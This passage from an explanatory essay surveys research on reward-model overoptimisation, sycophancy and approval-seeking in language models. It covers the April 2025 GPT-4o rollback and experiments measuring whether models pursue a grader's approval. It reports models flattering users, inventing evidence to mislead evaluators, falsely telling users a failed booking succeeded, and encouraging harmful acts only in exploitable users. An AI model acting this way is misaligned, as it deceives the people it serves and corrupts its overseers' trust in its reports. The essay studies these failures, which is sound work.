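The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, it gives these results:

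| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | Answers to choose from, $n$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Picking from 22,000 answers does no more good than picking from six. Picking from 24 million does no more good than taking the first answer the starting model writes. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

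The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same effect. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, so divergence isn't a reliable measure of how hard a system has been optimised.

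Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Making the assistant larger hardly changed the amount of overoptimisation, though the experiment compared only two sizes. A penalty on drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

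### Why true quality falls

Random error in the score can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to how much each varies:

$$\text{expected gain in quality}=\text{gain in score}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

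If answer quality and the noise in the reward model's score vary equally, half of every gain in score reflects a real improvement in the answers, so more optimisation never makes them worse. This may not hold if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that it is occasionally enormous.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to features that track quality only within the range of the training data. If longer answers were better among the examples, a proxy may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length doesn't improve them. Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic about raters, only patterned errors favoured the approval theory, not random ones.

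The experiment measures only one of the two gaps, the one between the reward model's scores and the labeller's judgements. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the results don't cover cases where the labeller misjudges an answer, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' judgements perfectly would also have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

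### Later measurements

Some later training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. The cause must therefore be optimising hard on a limited set of raters' choices, with or without a separate reward model.

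Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They treat optimisation as picking from a large pool of answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, so even a perfect judge gains slowly. A judge that has seen only $M$ comparisons is limited further:

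$$\text{gain in true quality}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, and $p$ is the share of answers in the pool that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and increasing $K$ further risks overoptimisation. Developers should therefore allow more divergence only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

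They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ as predicted, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%.

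Using an AI model in place of human judges may also make proxies look better than they are. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge and its proxies belong to the same model family, and the paper raises the possibility that such judges keep the preferences of the models they were built from. If the gold judge and its proxies share preferences, their agreement would partly reflect those preferences rather than what people want. All the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment also came from one family, GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different families, which reduces the risk but doesn't replace a test with people.

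### When optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs

Sycophancy can arise because raters themselves prefer flattering answers, a problem the gold-model experiments leave out. The best-known evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. It also found that reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones.

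A preference for agreement in the data doesn't guarantee a more sycophantic assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it produces one. They consider a user who states a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct it. Idealised reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the reply's score and $k$ is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the starting model agrees with probability $q$, then

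$$\text{change in }P(\text{agree})=\frac{q(1-q)}{Z}\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{kr}\big]-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{kr}\big]\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor. Agreement increases exactly when the average of $e^{kr}$ is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. For example, take a starting model that agrees 20% of the time and a reward model that scores every agreeing reply one point above every correcting one. At $k=1$ the assistant agrees about 40% of the time, and at $k=2$ about 65%. If the starting model never agrees, $q$ is zero and nothing changes.

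Weak optimisation makes agreement more common only if agreeing replies have the higher average score. Strong optimisation gives the highest scores much more weight, so it can make agreement more common even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose all correcting replies score 1, while nine tenths of agreeing replies score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 3. The average agreeing reply scores only 0.3, so at $k=0.5$ agreement falls from 20% to about 17%. At $k=2$ it rises to about 58%, because the few charming replies now make up most of the output. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised version would conclude that the reward model discourages flattery.

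Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores back to raters. They take pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies get the higher mean score whenever the average log-odds are positive. A majority for agreement in most pairs isn't enough, because a few near-unanimous preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If raters prefer agreement 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% to 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09 and correcting replies get a slightly higher mean score.

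Researchers tested how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake over replies that correct it. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ replies, made answers more sycophantic as $n$ grew. On the rest, it made them less sycophantic. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, so the replies may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

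This helps to explain why preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. In their work on small open models, Yang and colleagues found an increase in only four of nine comparisons. The outcome should depend on the mix of prompts, the reward model, how strongly developers optimise for its reward, and how the starting model already behaves.

Raters could favour agreement with the user because it seems kind or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons in a chatbot.

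### How much flattery is in the data?

Measuring sycophancy by agreement alone can exaggerate it, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) assessed both whether each user's claim was valid and how far the reply endorsed it, using three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's paid raters judged answers to their own requests. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment samples raters in five countries to study differences in values.

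The table shows the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable reply minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and in all three collections the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference is legitimate, since it appears where the user is right. This counts against the idea that raters reward flattery everywhere. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and these may be the conversations in which people most need to hear that they are wrong. Even data in which agreement is mostly deserved could teach a reward model that agreement is good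 in general. The study didn't train a model on the raters' choices, so it doesn't show how much of this preference a model would learn.

Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the gap. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score then inherits the judge's blind spots. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

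They trained a small Llama model against 20 such rubrics and, separately, against 20 that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the models trained on the values and those trained on their opposites grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause the problem, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can reward flattery, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

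Their largest effect required no further training. They gave 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a paragraph about the user before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement. Putting that conversation between the profile and the question weakened the profile's effect. How much a model flatters therefore depends partly on what it has just read about the user, and a test with anonymous questions can miss this.

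### More convincing without being more correct

A model could exploit the limits of what raters can check, as well as their liking for sycophantic answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the truth.

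Reinforcement learning raised evaluators' approval rate for the story answers by 6 or 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and for the programs by 14 points, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points for the story answers, with a reward model trained for that task, and by 18 points for the programs. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories. They also wrote less readable programs, some of which passed all the evaluators' tests without being fully correct.

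*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but its experiment with questions about stories had serious problems. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll inspected the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. The assistant couldn't learn the right answers, and the reward model couldn't have recognised them, so the assistant could earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

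They repeated the experiment with a newer model, full stories for both the assistant and the reward model, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. For the programs, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't test how much this mattered.

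Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic, since human raters often can't check long source material either. That is true of some work, such as a research report whose sources nobody has time to read. But they had presented their setup as ordinary practice, and the rerun suggests that a model will learn to give correct answers when it can find them and the grader can recognise them. Their result is better evidence about tasks where a good bluff earns at least as much reward as honest work.

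### A flawed target and a flawed goal

These findings suggest that by the time developers start reinforcement learning, they have already replaced "a good answer" with "an answer that this reward model scores highly" as the target. The reward model favours confident answers and, on a sizeable minority of questions, answers that agree with a mistaken user. Even an assistant trained perfectly on this target would pursue a goal that is close to the intended one but different from it.

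These results don't establish that a trained assistant wants approval. Best-of-$n$ sampling makes this especially clear because it doesn't change the assistant's weights. The model writes the same range of drafts, and a separate program passes on the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model gives agreement higher scores, users receive more flattery as $n$ grows, even though any goals the model has don't change. Shapira and colleagues' result is also about which replies become more common, and would hold even for a system with no goals.

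Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but several different changes would produce the same flattery. The assistant could acquire a habit of agreeing, a mistaken belief that users are usually right, or a desire for their approval. The most suggestive observation is that, before they saw any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who welcomed it. A system that wanted approval would behave like this, but so would one that had picked up ordinary tact from human conversation.

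## What happens when users' own approval becomes the training signal?

Paid raters often judge answers to other people's questions and follow written guidelines, while chatbot users who click thumbs-up judge answers to their own questions, often about their own plans, without guidelines. Developers have good reasons to train on these clicks, which cost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But users have more reason than raters to favour an answer that takes their side, and the assistant often has information about the user who will judge its answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using an added reward based on such clicks, and withdrew the update within days.

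### Five days in April

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update included changes to the model's memory, the freshness of its data and its use of user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

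OpenAI scores each answer with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one under the old rewards. Adding the thumbs data raises the flattering answer's score by 0.6 points, and some other change raises it by another 0.6. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.4 points, so an engineer who tests the changes separately sees it win both times. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and reinforcement learning makes flattering answers more common.

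OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it fixed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

By then users had posted many examples. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit user who pitched a joke business selling "shit on a stick". The model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised mental health concerns.

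### The launch decision

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

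*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered people extravagantly. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

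OpenAI therefore went wrong twice by relying on users' approval, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. If users like flattery, they will also favour a flattering model in an A/B test, so the test couldn't independently check the thumbs reward. The expert testers could provide that check because they judged the model against the company's written standard, which already discouraged sycophancy.

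The public then loudly rejected a model that test users had preferred. One explanation is that each click rates a single reply, and praise that pleases someone once may grate by the tenth time. Another is that flattery is easier to recognise in a screenshot of someone else's conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, supports the first explanation. In it, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT develops.

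But people can only complain about flattery they notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said at the time that people complained because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that later systems would be better at it.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two posts OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
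- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users opt in to trying models early
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy
- weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback
- let users choose between personalities
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned users to a version from late March called GG. Chief executive Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GG remained the default into the summer, when some people spent hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with their delusions. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people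 who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises a less agreeable model would have prevented.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI also kept its promise to let users choose a personality, but its promises about launch decisions are harder for outsiders to check.

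In later tests of 14 current models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the rate of inappropriate agreement before the models saw any user profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to the bottom. The test messages came from invented users, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations. But all 14 models learned from human text and had further training, so learning from people doesn't inevitably make a model heavily sycophantic.

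Many users complained that the less agreeable GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored access to its earlier models within about a week of GPT-5's release, according to Platformer. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that GPT-5.2 lacked its warmth, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Public complaints had pushed OpenAI away from flattery in April 2025, but these later complaints pushed it back towards a model known for flattery. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to correct a training signal based on approval.

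### How strong is the evidence against the thumbs?

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. Isolating the effect of the thumbs reward would require repeating the training without it and keeping everything else the same, and OpenAI has described no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

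It is also unclear how new this kind of training was. The software developer Willison (2025), commenting on the longer post under the same title, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. The shorter post, however, describes thumbs feedback as part of how the company teaches its models. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Pre-release versions trained heavily on these choices scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning.

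So users' approval had probably shaped GPT-4o well before April 2025, and the update gave that approval more influence. This would explain why GG was also sycophantic. It also fits the finding, discussed below, that a GPT-4o version from November 2024 often sided with people who were in the wrong.

As with the reward-model experiments, none of this establishes that the model wanted approval, since a habit of praising people would look the same. The Sunday night repair is slight evidence for a habit, because a short written instruction reduced the flattery before anyone retrained the model, and a model intent on users' approval would have had a reason to continue. The evidence is only slight because a model that wanted approval from whoever wrote its instructions would also have stopped.

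### Learning which users to exploit

About six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested a more extreme version of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users so they could control exactly what kind of answer earned approval. The users talked with an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rated its replies good or bad. Training then made the well-rated replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model.

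The model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had returned, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the model supported them, so it learned to encourage them to do it.

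The researchers then made only 2% of the users in this second setting exploitable. The other 98% gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour of the 2% while still advising everyone else properly. If each of 100 users approves of only one kind of reply, a model that always gives sound advice gets 98 approvals, one that always encourages harm gets 2, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100. A developer who looks at the average would see approval only two points higher than if the model always gave sound advice, and no sign of what caused the increase.

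Models trained this way also often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, so the tests often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ at all. The tests contained no cues that the person was exploitable, so they did not trigger the harmful behavior.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. They also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the error but learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really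 wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers also let the trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This resembles the possibility raised earlier, that a model can learn to match people's errors by acquiring a false belief while its goal stays the same. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its replies, so we can't tell from it whether the model had adopted a new goal.

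The experiment shows what a model could learn from users' approval, but it is weak evidence of how often commercial models learn it. Small language models played the users, and the researchers wrote the exploitable ones to be gullible or over-dependent. They report that the model targeted these users even when it wasn't told they had these traits. They describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly because of the cost and partly because exposing people to these models could have been unethical.

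### How people respond to flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a study with real people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the top-voted comment said the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

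In one example, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top commenter explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also endorsed users more often than people did. The tendency was therefore common across the industry and present in GPT-4o before the April update.

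They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right", after the flattering reply | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
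| Imagined dispute, 804 people | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat, 800 people | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that took their side. In both the first and third experiments, reported in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They described the flattering and critical versions as objective or fair about equally often, so many of them apparently didn't recognise the flattery. Users who can't recognise flattery won't penalise it through their clicks.

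The live-chat comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery because neither chatbot was neutral. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the 13% may therefore come from a dislike of being condemned, which an honest and tactful adviser would not provoke. Participants also stated their intentions right after a single session, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or came back. People did return to HH more often in OpenAI's A/B tests, but HH differed from the other versions in many ways besides flattery.

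The most important finding for training is that users gave higher ratings to the same reply that left them less willing to repair a relationship. The harm falls largely on the user's friends and family, who are outside the conversation and can't rate the reply.

### Warmth can bring agreement with it

Flattery can also increase when developers don't reward approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using raters, clicks or reward models.

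On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, with one exception among the smaller models. They apparently retained the knowledge but gave correct answers less reliably in conversation.

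To check whether any retraining would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025, preprint) also trained three of the models on cold, blunt replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it still raised one model's errors by up to 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs.

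The most likely explanation is that people who want to be kind often soften the truth in their writing, so a model that learns to sound kinder may also learn to soften the truth. A nearby goal could enter this way through the goal prior, before any grader makes a mistake. The result is less surprising because the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, and a model trained on such language might be expected to validate mistaken beliefs too. That wouldn't as easily explain why the model also made more mistakes when users expressed no belief.

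Cheng and colleagues found that when the advice was the same, a friendly tone did not change participants' judgements of who was in the right. A warm manner therefore seems harmless in itself. The risk is that training a model to be warm also changes its advice. OpenAI's April update was partly meant to improve ChatGPT's personality, so some of the update's sycophancy could have arisen this way, although nobody has tested this.

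### Do developers train for engagement?

Critics often accuse chatbot companies of training models to maximise engagement, meaning how long people talk to a chatbot, how often they return, and whether they still use it a month later. The public evidence supports some weaker claims.

The best-documented case comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would give a heart. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with user retention. New users whose first-day rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers then trained versions of a Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested them on real users.

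| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. A 28% increase raises that from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280, so more than 998,000 replies still get none. The reward model learned from a small and unusual sample, in which companionship and personal writing were common. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

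Meta's researchers had chosen hearts as a signal because they were associated with people staying, but people also tend to leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one. As a result, the most heavily trained version began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and repeated it turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

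This is a documented case of training on a proxy for engagement, tested on real users. It doesn't establish that Meta trains its released models this way, or that any model has acquired the goal of keeping people talking. The goodbyes are evidence against that goal in this model, and they look much more like a habit that happened to earn hearts.

The evidence about OpenAI concerns product decisions and doesn't establish that the company uses return rates or time spent as a reward in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and that HH did well on it. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo that set goals including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson said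 that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

Choosing between finished versions partly by how often people return selects for engagement, even if engagement isn't part of any reward. The pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because picking one of five candidates provides at most 2.3 bits of selection, whereas a training run adjusts the model over thousands of steps. But if a company chooses this way at every update, its models can still change a lot over time, and the April launch shows that one such choice can matter.

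Return rates are a reasonable sign of usefulness for someone who wants help with spreadsheets, but a worse one for someone who is lonely. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, extended daily use was associated with worse wellbeing. The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Heavy use could harm people, or people who are already struggling could use chatbots more. Either way, a developer who rewards heavy use would give extra weight to the conversations of people who are doing badly.

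Han and colleagues list retention among the signals they would like to explore next, but warn that it is hard to model because it depends on events over weeks rather than on any particular reply. A developer who wants users to return will find it easier to train on an immediate signal that tends to accompany retention, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. So even a company that cares only about engagement may end up training its models for approval.

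## Do current models pursue the task or the grader's approval?

An assistant that flatters people might want their approval, or it might only have a habit that earned approval in training. Similarly, a coding agent that passes its tests could be trying to write good code or to satisfy whatever scores the code. Both aims produce the same program as long as the grader rewards good code.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this problem in 2022 with an agent trained to play a video game. During training, the coin that earned a reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to run right, which had always led to the coin.

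Developers can fix that agent by putting the coin in different places during training, so that running right no longer reliably earns reward. They can't separate the task from the grader's approval in the same way, because training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. An agent that correctly predicts which answers the grader will score highly will earn full reward, however varied the tasks are. But researchers can change a model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

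### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The most direct test of this kind is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about the coding styles that OpenAI's grader and users prefer. In one copy's documents, the grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users favour explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

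The researchers taught the model each party's preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt. A model might not believe preferences stated in a prompt, or it might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. Training on documents avoids this by making the belief part of what the model already knows. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described only what each party rewards, because a model that read about other AIs writing comprehensions might simply imitate those AIs.

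Changing the belief about the grader alone would not have been enough. A model that hears the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and started writing them. Putting the two parties in direct conflict removes this ambiguity. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, then

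$$\text{grader gap}=R(\text{grader for, users against})-R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

Four idealised models show how to read the result:

| What determines the code | Grader for, users against | Grader against, users for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's wishes | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Users' wishes | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| A fixed habit of writing comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
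| Chance | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The subtraction also removes any effect that the documents have on both copies equally, such as bringing comprehensions to mind.

Højmark and colleagues mostly compare log-odds, the logarithm of $R/(1-R)$, because a strong effect can produce only a small gap in percentage points when a model nearly always writes comprehensions anyway. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does a rise from 98% to about 99.8%.

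They compared four parties: the grader, people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law should matter least to a model writing code, so it serves as a baseline. They also used three style choices that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. A gap that appeared for only one style choice might come from the wording of its documents.

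### Models with known aims

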